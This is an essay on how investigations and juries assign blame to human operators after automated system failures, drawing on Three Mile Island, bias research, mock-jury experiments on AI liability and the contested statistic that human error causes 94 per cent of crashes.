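# Blaming human operators in investigations of automated system failures

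## What it means to blame the operator of an automated system

Blaming the operator means attributing an automated system's failure mainly to the person who was controlling, supervising or working alongside it at the time. The operator might be an airline pilot, the safety driver in a self-driving test car, a nurse drawing a drug from a computerised cabinet, or an engineer who approved a software change. Operators make mistakes, and some deserve the blame. Others are blamed because they were the last people able to act, after designers, managers and regulators had already determined most of what could happen.

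People usually call the operator's part in a failure "human error". They apply this label after the event to an action or omission that departed from what they expected, whatever led to it. The label identifies that somebody did the wrong thing but doesn't explain why it seemed right at the time. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish observed in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that people who invoke human error generally mean the operator's error and leave out the errors of the system's designers.

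### The inquiries that follow a failure

A fatal failure usually sets off several inquiries at once, and the people running them want to know different things about the same operator.

A safety investigation exists to prevent a recurrence. *Annex 13* (2016), the aircraft accident standard set by the UN's civil aviation agency, ICAO, makes prevention the sole objective and excludes apportioning blame or liability. ICAO first adopted Annex 13 in 1951, added the objective of an investigation in a 1975 amendment, and added a provision on separating proceedings about blame from the accident investigation only in 1994. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) works under a similar rule. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 831.4 Nature of investigation*, its investigations have no adverse parties and do not determine anyone's rights, liabilities or blame.

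In a criminal case, prosecutors try to prove that a particular person committed an offence, and a conviction brings punishment. A civil court decides who must pay for the harm, using a lower standard of proof. In a company inquiry, managers ask whether staff followed the rules and whether to discipline them. The employer has a stake in the outcome because it often wrote those rules, chose the equipment and expects to be a defendant in the civil case.

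Safety investigators finish with a statement of cause, which is hard to keep separate from blame. The NTSB's formal statement is the "probable cause", although the governing provision allows for "one or more". A report may also list contributing factors, which helped bring about the accident but which investigators ranked lower. ICAO's definitions don't rank the two. A cause is any action, omission, event or condition that led to the accident, and a contributing factor is one whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe. A misleading warning light could fit either definition. If investigators call the pilot's action a cause and the light a contributing factor, most readers will take the pilot to be at fault, even though ICAO cautions that neither term implies fault. The international pilots' federation, IFALPA, repeats that caution in its position paper *Removal of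 "Causes" in Final Reports of Annex 13 Investigations* (2023), which proposes the change named in its title.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where responsibility for an action is wrongly attributed to a person who had limited control over an automated system's behaviour. Automation divides control among the software, the engineers who wrote it, the managers who set the procedures and the regulators who approved the result, but responsibility tends to stay with the person at the controls. Elish gives the example of a US aviation regulation that makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft and the final authority over its operation. The regulation stayed the same for decades while autopilots took over most of the flying.

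A car's crumple zone is metal that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone reverses this by blaming the operator as the system's one faulty part, which protects what Elish calls the integrity of the technological system, meaning the belief that the machine itself was sound.

Operators can end up with the blame without anyone planning it. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot is working correctly as long as it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then cannot cope, the machine has not malfunctioned under the terms of its certificate, so the pilot is the only component that can have failed. Elish interprets the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009 this way. Her wording on intent changed slightly between 2016 and 2019. The abstract for a 2016 conference talk, preserved on the University of Miami School of Law's page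 *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'*, says the operator may "accidentally or intentionally" be a component "intended to bear the brunt" of the penalties. The 2019 article says the operator bears the brunt, accidentally or intentionally, which is more coherent.

Scapegoating, unlike a moral crumple zone, requires someone to choose a person to blame while knowing, or deliberately avoiding finding out, that the fault lies elsewhere. To prove scapegoating, an investigator needs evidence of that choice, such as a withheld log or a press statement that its drafters knew was incomplete. To show a moral crumple zone, an investigator needs evidence that the operator received more blame than their control over the system justified. Both can occur in the same case, but disproportionate blame alone does not prove bad faith.

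### Three Mile Island

Elish's first worked example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The best check on her account is *The Need for Change* (1979), the report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, which President Carter appointed under the mathematician John Kemeny.

A reactor of this type has two separate water circuits. Water in the primary circuit carries heat away from the core, and water in the secondary circuit absorbs that heat and turns to steam, which drives the turbine. At about 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, two maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe in the equipment that purifies the secondary water accidentally cut off the flow of feedwater to the steam generators. The turbine and reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a core keeps producing heat after shutdown, and the backup feedwater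 could not reach the steam generators because someone had left valves closed after a test two days before.

Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve opened as intended to lower it. The valve sat on top of the pressurizer, the tank that regulates the circuit's pressure. When the pressure dropped again, the valve stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

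A light in the control room indicated that the valve was shut, but the President's Commission found that it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close, not the valve's actual position. The operators believed the light and did not heed other readings that pointed to a leak. The emergency procedure for a stuck relief valve did not state that coolant would keep escaping until someone closed a second valve to block the line.

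Meanwhile the emergency cooling system had started automatically and was pumping water into the primary circuit at 1,000 gallons a minute. The crew were watching the water level in the pressurizer. Because the leak was at the top of that tank, the level there rose even as the circuit lost water. The operators' training had conditioned them to hold this level steady, and they feared that the plant was "going solid", or filling completely with water, so they cut the flow to less than 100 gallons a minute. Much of the core was then uncovered for long periods and severely damaged. The Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

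### What the headlines said and what the Commission said

Within a week of the accident, on 4 April, *Accident Traced to Error* (Burko and Neikirk, 1979) in the Harrisburg *Patriot* reported from unnamed sources that closed backup valves had triggered it. The Commission later found that those valves had no significant effect on the outcome. Elish quotes a front-page *Los Angeles Times* headline of 11 April that blamed the accident "primarily on human error". She also quotes an Associated Press story from May that opened with operators turning a minor accident into a major one and mentioned the poor design of control rooms only at the end. By contrast, *The ordeal at Three Mile Island* (1979), published in the trade magazine Nuclear News on 6 April, listed design deficiency, mechanical failure and human error together.

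The most authoritative version of the case against the operators came in August, from investigators at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that had licensed the plant. According to NZPA-Reuter's *Human error main cause of accident at Three Mile Island*, they concluded that the equipment and emergency procedures would have prevented the serious consequences if the operators had let them work. They attributed the shutdown of the pumps to an unwarranted "mind set" against overfilling the reactor, and added that operators at other plants had acted similarly in less serious accidents. That last finding is hard to reconcile with blaming the operators, because if crews at several plants make the same mistake, the likelier explanation is something they share, such as their training or their instruments.

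After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC, whose own licensing and oversight were in question, judged the operators more harshly than the plant's owner, Metropolitan Edison, did. The blame therefore did not come simply from a company protecting itself. Time's *Human error is to blame* described a film the utility was showing to visitors that attributed the accident to a combination of equipment failures, ambiguous instruments and operator failures. The magazine treated this as a glib explanation that the NRC's findings had overtaken, and remarked that the NRC report would comfort those who design and build reactors.

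The Kemeny Commission, which reported in October, agreed with the NRC investigators that the accident would have been minor if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on, but denied that this fact identified the fundamental causes. It found that the operators took improper actions and failed to take correct ones, and it also found problems with the control room. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and the crew could not suppress the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel. The printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind events and at one point jammed. One of the plant's operators had complained about the control room after an incident in April 1978, and the utility had done nothing.

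People outside the plant had also foreseen the mistake. In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, whose reactor was also made by Babcock & Wilcox, and the operators there interfered with the emergency cooling too. Thirteen months before the Three Mile Island accident, a senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox warned in a memorandum that the same error could lead to a very serious accident under other circumstances. He urged that operators receive clear instructions, but none went out. An NRC official and an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority raised the same danger, also without result.

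*Human Factors Evaluation of Control Room Design and Operator Performance* (Malone, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 1980), a study for the NRC's special inquiry, went further than the Commission. Malone and colleagues built a full-scale mock-up of the consoles from photographs and had the crew on duty that morning walk through the first 150 minutes. A short operator standing at the front panels could not see 503 of the 1,900 displays on the vertical panels. Staff had made 800 changes to the labels on the controls and displays. Diagnosing faults was the skill the job most required, but operators spent only 5 per cent of their training time on simulators. The training still complied fully with government standards. Malone and colleagues did not dispute that operator error was a significant cause, but they concluded that the errors came from equipment design, the presentation of information, procedures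 and training, and were "not due to operator deficiencies".

Elish is too hard on the Commission in one place. She quotes its remark that, "except for human failures", the major accident would have been a minor incident, and takes it as a sign that even this report contrasted failing people with working technology. But the commissioners had just explained that "people-related problems" meant more than the shortcomings of individuals, and they went on to name the management of the key organisations and the regulator. Her criticism fits the headlines and the NRC's August report much better. It also fits the milder wording that survives in *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade body, which attributes the accident to equipment failure and the operators' "inability" to understand the reactor's condition. That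 wording places the difficulty in the crew, whereas the Commission found it largely in their training, procedures and control panels.

### The limit of the concept

Three Mile Island also shows why the term "limited control" needs care. The operators had a great deal of physical control. They throttled the emergency cooling, which turned a leak into a meltdown, but they lacked the information and training to know what that action would do. Elish allows for this by writing of operators with limited "knowledge, capacity, or control", but each of the three has to be established separately, with evidence. An operator who had good information, adequate training and time to act, but was not paying attention, is not a moral crumple zone, even if the machine is complex.

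Not every failure of automation leads to blaming the operator. Elish gives the counterexample of the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine that gave massive overdoses in six known accidents in the 1980s. The software and the manufacturer were blamed. She suggests two reasons. First, the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already assigned the fault after months of inquiry. Second, the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, except from patients' reports of pain. One case cannot establish a rule, but the effect of the delay is a reason to be wary of verdicts reached in the first week.

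Because the concept describes misattribution, it can only be the result of an investigation. Someone who begins by calling the operator a moral crumple zone has assumed the very thing that needs proof, just as someone who begins with "human error" has. This applies to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, whom Elish discusses, as much as to anyone else. Two influences can bias the work before it starts: the habits and interests that draw blame towards the nearest person, and the much-repeated statistic that human error causes most accidents. With those in view, the investigation runs in this order:

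1. Test the company's first public account against the system's own records.
2. Reconstruct what the operator saw and knew at each moment.
3. Examine the interface, and whether it showed the true state of the machine.
4. Examine the training, including what the manufacturer chose to leave out of it.
5. Examine the oversight role, and whether a person could do the watching that the job required.
6. Examine any overrides, and whether bypassing the check had become ordinary practice.
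7. Judge the operator's conduct against what a similarly qualified person would have done in the same situation.
8. Write the finding of cause.

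## Why blame settles on the nearest person

Blame falls on the operator for several reasons. People who know the outcome of an event overestimate how foreseeable it was. They also tend to stop at a human act when they trace the causes. Laws and company rules often make one person responsible for a whole operation. An organisation can usually punish or retrain a person more cheaply than it can change a design. Researchers have also tested whether people blame a human more than a machine when both have failed.

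### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an outcome as having been more foreseeable than it was. In the classic experiment, reported in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (1975, reprinted 2003), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave five groups of students an account of a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. He told four of the groups how it had ended, giving each a different ending, and asked all five how likely each of the four endings had been: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Students who heard no ending gave a British victory a probability of about 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Knowing the ending also changed which details students considered relevant. An investigator choosing evidence after a crash faces the same risk, because the one warning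 that turned out to matter stands out from all the others.

FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an atlas of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to replicate hindsight bias, two of which failed. The successful one, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants. In *Hindsight bias*, part of a later book, Fischhoff credits much of the idea to Roberta Wohlstetter's 1962 history of Pearl Harbor, which described how hindsight led people to blame the navy commander for missing signals that were hard to pick out from the noise before the attack.

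Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the person judging knows everything the decision-maker knew. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked participants to rate a physician's decision to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients die from it. Participants rated the decision more highly when told that the patient lived than when told that he died, although the stated odds were the same.

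Baron and Hershey's first experiment had only 20 participants, who each saw two versions of the same decision, one with a good outcome and one with a bad outcome. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports a replication with 692 people who each saw only one version. The gap between ratings of the two versions was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original, and it appeared even among people who said that outcomes should not count. Seeing both versions probably makes people rate them more consistently. Accident investigators normally see only the version that ended badly. An operator may have dismissed the same alarm fifty times without harm, but no inquiry would have examined those decisions.

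### Where the search for causes stops

A chain of causes has no natural end. The operators at Three Mile Island decided to cut the cooling water. An investigator could trace that decision to their training, then to an engineer's warning that never reached them, and then ask why the manufacturer let the warning lapse. Investigators have to stop somewhere, and where they stop largely determines who looks responsible.

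Investigators may be tempted to stop at the operator's action because a deliberate act, unlike a stuck valve, does not seem to need further explanation. As Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) note in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, earlier research suggests that people find voluntary acts better explanations than physical causes. Evidence about the operator is also easier to get. A data recorder may time the operator's last action to the second, while the reasons for a poor display may be recorded only in another company's files.

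People also tend to treat rule-breaking as a cause. Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures* (2022), describes an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser in which a receptionist runs out of pens after an administrative assistant and a professor each take one. The department's rules allow only assistants to take pens. Participants on average said that the professor had caused the shortage and the assistant had not. People may likewise see an operator who departed from a procedure as a cause of an accident, but not a training manager whose inadequate course met government standards, as the course at Three Mile Island did.

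Stopping at the designer instead has the same problem, because the designer also worked within somebody else's budget and specification. If investigators trace everything back, they may spread responsibility over so many people that nobody has to act. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called this the "problem of many hands". Safety investigators can use a more practical test, which is to continue until they find conditions that somebody can change and whose removal would prevent a recurrence. By that test, stopping at the operators' action at Three Mile Island would be too early.

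### Rules that name one person

A US rule makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft so that somebody has clear authority to decide in an emergency. The rule assigns this duty before anything has gone wrong, but people easily mistake it for a finding about cause afterwards. A captain can be responsible for an aircraft whose sensors fail without having caused the failure.

Judges who use algorithms are in a similar position. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), as Avery recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use computerised risk scores as long as they considered other factors too. The judge therefore answers for the decision, even in a court where judges almost never depart from the score.

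Other legal rules move responsibility up to the organisation. An employer generally answers for an employee's share of fault. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) cite the Pennsylvania case *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which the jury assigned 19 per cent of the fault to an employee and 45 per cent to the employer, and the court added the two together. Unlike an employee, an AI system is not a legal person under American tort law, so a jury that thinks the AI was at fault has to assign its share to a person or company. The European Union has chosen strict liability for AI products released from 9 December 2026, so an injured person need not prove the company negligent.

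### The cheaper remedy

An employer can suspend or retrain an operator within days. A design change may need the manufacturer, the regulator and every other customer to act, and it can amount to admitting that the machines already in use are unsafe. Awad and colleagues give the example of car safety. Before the 1960s, people blamed crashes on the driver's error or negligence, and manufacturers faced little liability for injuries to the people inside. Manufacturers improved their designs only after new laws forced them to.

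Besides costing money, a safer design can make a product less useful. Avery points out that a semi-autonomous car that kept prompting its driver to pay attention would lose much of its value, since people want such cars in order to avoid the effort of driving. A warning or a training course leaves the product unchanged. But under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, a manufacturer must adopt a reasonable safer design where one exists and cannot rely on a warning that leaves a significant risk.

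Retraining is the right remedy when one operator lacked a skill that colleagues had. But it leaves the hazard in place if the next operator will face the same display and workload. Retraining also gives the company a reason to name the operator in its first public statement.

### Blame after a handoff

Avery tested how potential jurors assign fault after a handoff, in which a machine passes control or a decision to a person. He recruited US citizens eligible for jury service through Prolific, an online research platform.

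In the car experiment, 30 people each read 16 accident reports. In every report, the AI had told the driver to take over before the crash. The reports varied in how much recent practice the driver had, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control. Participants rated fault on a scale from 0 ("definitely the human driver") to 100 ("definitely the AI"). The mean rating was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28. The result hardly changed when other groups of 30 weighed the driver against the AI's developers (12.5) or the company that created it (15.4).

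Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, blame, factual cause, legal liability and proximate cause, the legal term for a cause sufficient to make someone liable. Their answers were nearly identical across the questions. Readers may therefore fail to separate cause from blame, however carefully the NTSB words its statement.

The car experiment had no version in which one human handed control to another, so it cannot show how much the machine's involvement affected blame. In some reports the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, and participants may have blamed whoever was driving.

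In Avery's bail experiment, 130 people read about a judge who followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a 26-year-old Black man, when $5,000 would arguably have been more standard. The man could not pay and spent a significant time in jail, although the charges were eventually dropped. Researchers who audited the court later suspected racial bias. Half the participants were told that the recommendation came from an AI, and half that it came from a human expert. On a blame scale from 0 (the judge) to 100 (the adviser), the mean was 37.6 for the AI and 46.8 for the human expert.

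The machine's effect was therefore about nine points, far less than the car result alone would suggest. Avery attributes this effect to moral capacity. Participants rated the judge at 63 out of 100 for the moral capacity the task required, the human expert at 50 and the AI at 18, and they tended to assign more fault to those they rated higher. The relationship was weak, and Avery did not vary moral capacity independently, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

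Avery calls the overall pattern "fumble bias" and tested whether education corrects it. Eighty people read the AI version of the bail case, and half of them also read about research showing that handoffs put the recipient at a disadvantage. The mean was 38.3 without this information and 49.4 with it. But the informed group read explicitly that handoffs set people up for failure, which came close to giving them the answer. Opinions also varied more in that group, and Avery suggests that some participants may have blamed the judge more after reading about the research. He did not repeat the test with the car crash.

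In the bail experiment's story, the judge had to review every case and was ultimately responsible, so a reader could reasonably assign the judge more than half the fault. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people treat human and machine advisers differently, but weaker evidence that they blamed the judge too much. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* (Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2022) describes a clearer case of misplaced blame.

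### When the human and the machine both err

Awad and colleagues described cars with a primary driver and a secondary driver who monitors the primary driver and can intervene. Either could be a human or a machine. In the most relevant stories, the primary driver heads towards a pedestrian, the secondary driver fails to step in, and the pedestrian dies. Participants rated each driver separately on 100-point scales for blame and for causing the death.

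When a human and a machine shared the car, the human's blame score was about 17 points higher on a 100-point scale in each of the first two studies, of 786 and 382 people. The gap fell to 10.7 points when 375 people read the story as a realistic newspaper article, and to 2.6 when YouGov repeated that study with a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. This last drop probably reflects the change of participants, since the two studies had the same design. The human still scored higher in 33 of 40 demographic groups in the YouGov sample, but the overall difference was small.

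An earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues' *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), gives the mean blame score for every combination of drivers. In the first study, two humans sharing a car scored about 74 each, and a human sharing with a machine scored between 73 and 78. A machine scored about 68 when it shared with another machine, but only 53 to 57 when it shared with a human. People therefore blamed a human about as much whether the other driver was a human or a machine, but blamed a machine less when the other driver was a human. This fits poorly with the image of a crumple zone, in which the human absorbs extra blame.

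Participants blamed the machine when it alone was at fault. When a human was driving correctly and the car overrode them and swerved into a pedestrian, participants rated the car's blame at about 84 and the human's at 19. Having the last chance to act did not consistently attract more blame. In these experiments, being "nearest" depended less on the order of events than on being the human in a car where both the human and the machine had failed.

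### Where the machine's share goes

Nguyen and colleagues studied how jurors reassign an AI system's share of the fault when the AI cannot legally be held at fault. In their November 2026 experiment, 199 US participants acted as mock jurors in two of four cases involving generative AI, such as a leaked manuscript and a loss of business data. They first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI system. After learning that the AI was not a legal person, they divided the fault again among the other three.

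Most participants never blamed the AI. Of the 190 whose answers passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 per cent) gave it some fault at least once. One wrote, when reallocating it: "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden." Many others gave some of it to the user or the victim, which the researchers call "leakage". How often this happened depends on what they count as a leak. Three jurors who began with the same allocation illustrate the difference:

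| Allocation (per cent) | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror A, without the AI | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror B, without the AI | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Juror C, without the AI | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Under one method, the deployer should take on all of the AI's fault, as an employer does for an employee. By that standard, jurors B and C both misplaced some of the AI's fault. The other method scales up the three remaining shares in proportion, as American courts commonly do when one party cannot pay. Juror B did this, so by the second standard only juror C misplaced any.

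Nguyen and colleagues found leakage in 71 of 97 judgements (73 per cent) by the first method and in 26 of 95 (27 per cent) by the second. These totals include cases where fault moved only to the victim. Fault moved to the user, the closest equivalent of an operator, in 48 of 97 judgements by the first method and 16 of 95 by the second.

The lower figure is the better measure of a tendency to blame the user, because a juror who keeps everyone's relative share the same has not singled anyone out. Even that figure may be too high, because some people might have changed their answers anyway, and no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still included.

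### Evidence in the other direction

In *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations*, Franklin, Awad and Lagnado (2021) found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones for the same mistakes. In their first study, 198 people each read six crash stories set in either simple or complex driving situations. In the second, 317 people each read five stories, and the researchers added novel situations, such as having to cross the centre line illegally to pass a stationary vehicle. The differences in blame were small, and the second study's results for simple situations were inconclusive. The researchers suggest that people may hold machines to a higher standard, but they did not test this.

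The most likely reason for the conflict is that each of Franklin and colleagues' stories had only one driver, so participants judging an automated car had no human at the controls to compare it with. The 2018 figures from Awad and colleagues support this explanation. When the only driver failed to swerve, a human scored 75.7 and a machine 75.6, and the machine's score fell only when a human shared control. This explains most of the disagreement, but not the extra blame that Franklin and colleagues found. Their stories also varied the difficulty of the situation, and their participants included people from the UK. Either difference could have contributed. The stories with shared control more closely match the situation of an operator supervising a machine.

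Other research has found that people do hold the companies behind the machine responsible. *Blaming Humans and Machines* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha, 2023) reports three studies with 1,153 people, which found high levels of blame for both developers and users. Avery's participants, by contrast, assigned developers very little. On his scale, they could assign fault to the developers only by taking it from the driver, whereas Lima and colleagues measured blame for each party separately. Nguyen and colleagues also cite research by Valerie Hans, who found that jurors held corporations to a higher standard of conduct than individuals.

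### From the public to investigators

The people in these experiments were mostly online volunteers who read short, invented stories in which the facts were already settled, whereas accident investigators spend most of their time establishing the facts. A vignette cannot show whether someone would have looked for the unanswered warning or tested the misleading display. Investigators also work in teams, over months, under rules such as ICAO's ban on apportioning blame. It is uncertain whether teamwork helps, since Avery notes that group discussion can push people towards more extreme positions.

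Expertise may offer some protection. In a sample of 181 doctors and medical students, the more senior people showed less outcome bias, though the group as a whole still showed it. Avery's education test also suggests that people judge the recipient of a handoff less harshly once they know how difficult the role is. But the NRC's investigators had technical knowledge and several months to work, and they still blamed the Three Mile Island accident mainly on the operators.

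## Checking the claim that human error causes most accidents

People who claim that human error causes most accidents usually cite a figure of 94 per cent for car crashes, 88 per cent for industrial accidents or 70 to 80 per cent for aviation. These figures measure different things, and only the road figures come from original studies that anyone can still check.

### One critical reason per crash

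The 94 per cent figure comes from the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey, which Congress asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, to carry out. Researchers listened to police and ambulance radio to reach crashes before anyone cleared the scene. They interviewed drivers and witnesses and examined the road and the vehicles. The national estimates use 5,470 crashes from July 2005 to December 2007. A crash qualified only if it happened between 6 a.m. and midnight, an ambulance or other medical crew had set out for it, and at least one light passenger vehicle needed towing.

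NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008), a report to Congress, explains how researchers coded each crash. They treated it as a simplified chain of events and identified the critical event that made the crash imminent, such as a car crossing the lane line. They then chose a critical reason, normally one per crash. This means the reason that most directly explains the critical event, often the last thing to go wrong before it. They also listed other factors that were present, but did not judge whether those factors had contributed.

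In one of the report's examples, a pickup truck had only 1/32 inch of tread left on its rear tyres. The driver accelerated to pass a minivan in the rain, lost control and hit a concrete barrier. NHTSA uses this case to illustrate "vehicle deficiency", yet the researchers recorded the critical reason as the driver's decision to go too fast for the conditions. In another case, a driver went past a stop sign that overgrown branches had completely covered, and the researchers assigned the critical reason to the road. They did not automatically assign the critical reason to the driver, but they had to choose one for each case.

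NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2015), by the statistician Santokh Singh, reports that researchers assigned the critical reason to the driver in 94 per cent of crashes, to the vehicle in 2 per cent and to the environment in 2 per cent, and could not determine it in the rest. Singh wrote that the critical reason is "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", nor as assigning fault. Bryant Walker Smith reports in *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* that several NHTSA officials had already told him they deliberately avoided the word causation. Officials at that time quoted 93 per cent, which is closer to the 93.4 per cent calculated from the unrounded estimates in a research note, NHTSA's *The National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008).

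The "driver" category also covers more than errors. About 3 per cent of the driver-related reasons were falling asleep, and more than 2 per cent were heart attacks or other physical impairments. The 2 per cent attributed to vehicles is probably too low, because the researchers mostly looked at vehicles from the outside and could have missed internal faults. A resident who wrote to Maine's legislature about vehicle safety inspections cited the figures of 94 per cent for drivers and 2 per cent for vehicles as evidence that inspections do not help. The survey cannot support that conclusion, because its researchers never inspected the vehicles in detail.

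### The same crashes counted differently

The share of crashes attributed to human error depends heavily on which factor investigators choose as the single reason for each crash. Suppose that in each of 100 crashes, removing any one of the listed factors would have prevented the crash.

| Crashes | Factors each crash needed, in order | Last factor |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | A hedge hides a junction; the driver pulls out without seeing the other car | Driver |
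| 20 | The tyres are worn; the driver follows too closely | Driver |
| 20 | A sharp bend has no warning sign; the tyres are worn; the driver goes too fast | Driver |
| 24 | The driver sets out tired; the driver brakes too late | Driver |
| 3 | A steep hill has no escape lane; the worn brakes fail | Vehicle |
| 3 | The tyres are worn; the car reaches an icy patch that nobody has gritted | Road |

A researcher who coded only the last factor would assign 94 crashes to drivers, 3 to vehicles and 3 to roads. But 56 of the crashes would not have happened without a road fault, and 46 would not have happened without a vehicle fault. Correcting a road or vehicle fault would have prevented 76 of the 100 crashes, including 70 of the 94 assigned to drivers. A researcher who coded only the first factor would assign 53 crashes to roads, 24 to drivers and 23 to vehicles.

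It would be equally true that better driving could have prevented 94 of these crashes. The three totals (94, 56 and 46) add up to 196 because most crashes appear in more than one of them, so they are not shares of a single 100 per cent, although people usually read the 94 that way. The example uses made-up proportions and assumes that remedies always work, which real ones do not. It shows that roads and vehicles can play a large role even when the driver share is 94 per cent, but measuring that role requires data from real crashes.

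### The Indiana study

Treat, Tumbas and colleagues made that kind of count in *Tri-Level Study of the Causes of Traffic Accidents* (1979). Their technicians attended 2,258 crashes in Monroe County, Indiana, in the 1970s, and a team that included engineers and a psychologist or sociologist examined 420 of them in depth. The study defined a cause as a deficiency without which the accident would not have occurred, and a crash could have any number of causes.

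In the in-depth cases, the team found at least a probable human cause in 92.6 per cent of crashes, an environmental cause in 33.8 per cent and a vehicle cause in 12.6 per cent. These add up to 139 per cent because some crashes had more than one kind of cause. When the team counted only the causes they were certain of, the figures fell to 70.7, 12.4 and 4.5 per cent. People who quote the study usually give the 92.6 per cent figure and leave out the 70.7 per cent figure and the overlap. Still, the study does not support the view that drivers rarely matter. At most 46 per cent of the crashes had a probable environmental or vehicle cause, well below the 76 per cent in the invented example.

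These percentages also depend on the standards used. The team compared drivers with an alert, sober person who drove defensively, but vehicles only with what manufacturers were then building. Treat and colleagues pointed out that they would have listed many more vehicle causes if their standard car had included radar-operated brakes. Many new cars now brake automatically, so a team applying today's standard to the same crashes would attribute a larger share to vehicles.

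Treat and colleagues were unusually candid about hindsight bias, citing Fischhoff's early experiments on it. They warned that removing a factor would not necessarily prevent every accident in which it was found. They also stressed that the remedy for a human cause might be a change to the car or the road.

David Shinar, who worked on the study, later said that people cite it for the wrong reasons. The psychologist Marc Green, in *Accident Statistics on Driver Error*, quotes him as saying that the study never purported to name "the cause of the accidents". The report uses the word "cause" throughout, so Shinar's statement is true only if he meant the sole or main cause. Other road studies used looser tests. Smith lists a British study from 1980 that identified driver error, pedestrian error or impairment as the main contributory factor in 95 per cent of crashes, and an American study from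 2001 in which a driver's error "caused or contributed to" 99 per cent.

### Factories and aircraft

The 88 per cent figure for industrial accidents is older and rests on much weaker evidence. H. W. Heinrich published it in 1931 in *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He attributed 88 per cent of accidents to unsafe acts and 10 per cent to unsafe mechanical or physical conditions, and classed 2 per cent as unpreventable. Manuele traced the surviving evidence in *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011). Heinrich took 12,000 cases from closed insurance claims and 63,000 from plant owners' records. He assigned each accident to either a person's unsafe act or a mechanical condition, never both.

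Nobody can repeat Heinrich's count. Manuele looked for Heinrich's research files and could not find them. Dan Petersen, a co-author of the fifth edition of Heinrich's book, told Manuele that he and his colleague had to rely on the earlier editions. The original records may not have been good enough either, since Manuele found that insurance claim reports rarely had a place to enter causes.

Studies that allowed more than one cause per injury got very different results. In 91,773 injury cases reported in Pennsylvania in 1953, hazardous conditions played a part in 92 per cent of the non-fatal injuries and unsafe acts in 93 per cent. For almost 80,000 injuries in 1960, both figures were about 98 per cent. Someone could blame either the workers or the factory by quoting only one of the two figures from either year.

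Manuele prefers a rule associated with the management writer W. Edwards Deming, that 85 per cent of problems lie in the system and 15 per cent with the worker. He says his review of more than 1,700 incident reports led him to a similar conclusion. But he also found that roughly 80 per cent of those reports gave inadequate information about causes, so his figure is as suspect as Heinrich's.

The figure of 70 to 80 per cent for aviation summarises separate reviews of accident reports rather than a single original study. Writers often add that human error was responsible "at least in part". The reviews cover different periods and types of flying, and not all use the same definition of human error. Some count only errors by the flight crew, while others include those by mechanics and air traffic controllers. The counts also depend on the investigators' decisions about cause, including their tendency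 to stop at the last human act. Green cites a 2009 review of 27 NTSB investigations, in which the Board had attributed causation to a human in 26. That proportion alone does not show whether people caused nearly all of those accidents or the Board's investigators nearly always name a person.

### From safety figure to sales argument

Supporters of automated vehicles used the 94 per cent figure to argue that removing drivers should prevent almost every crash. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* lists many of the officials who repeated the figure. Elaine Chao, then US transportation secretary, told Fox Business Network in January 2018 that human error was the reason for 94 per cent of accidents. Ohio's transport department used the figure in a 2020 report to justify automated vehicles, which it said would remove human error. Patrick McKenna, president of the association of state transport departments,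 told a Senate committee that human error led to over 90 per cent of fatal crashes, although the survey had not singled out fatal crashes.

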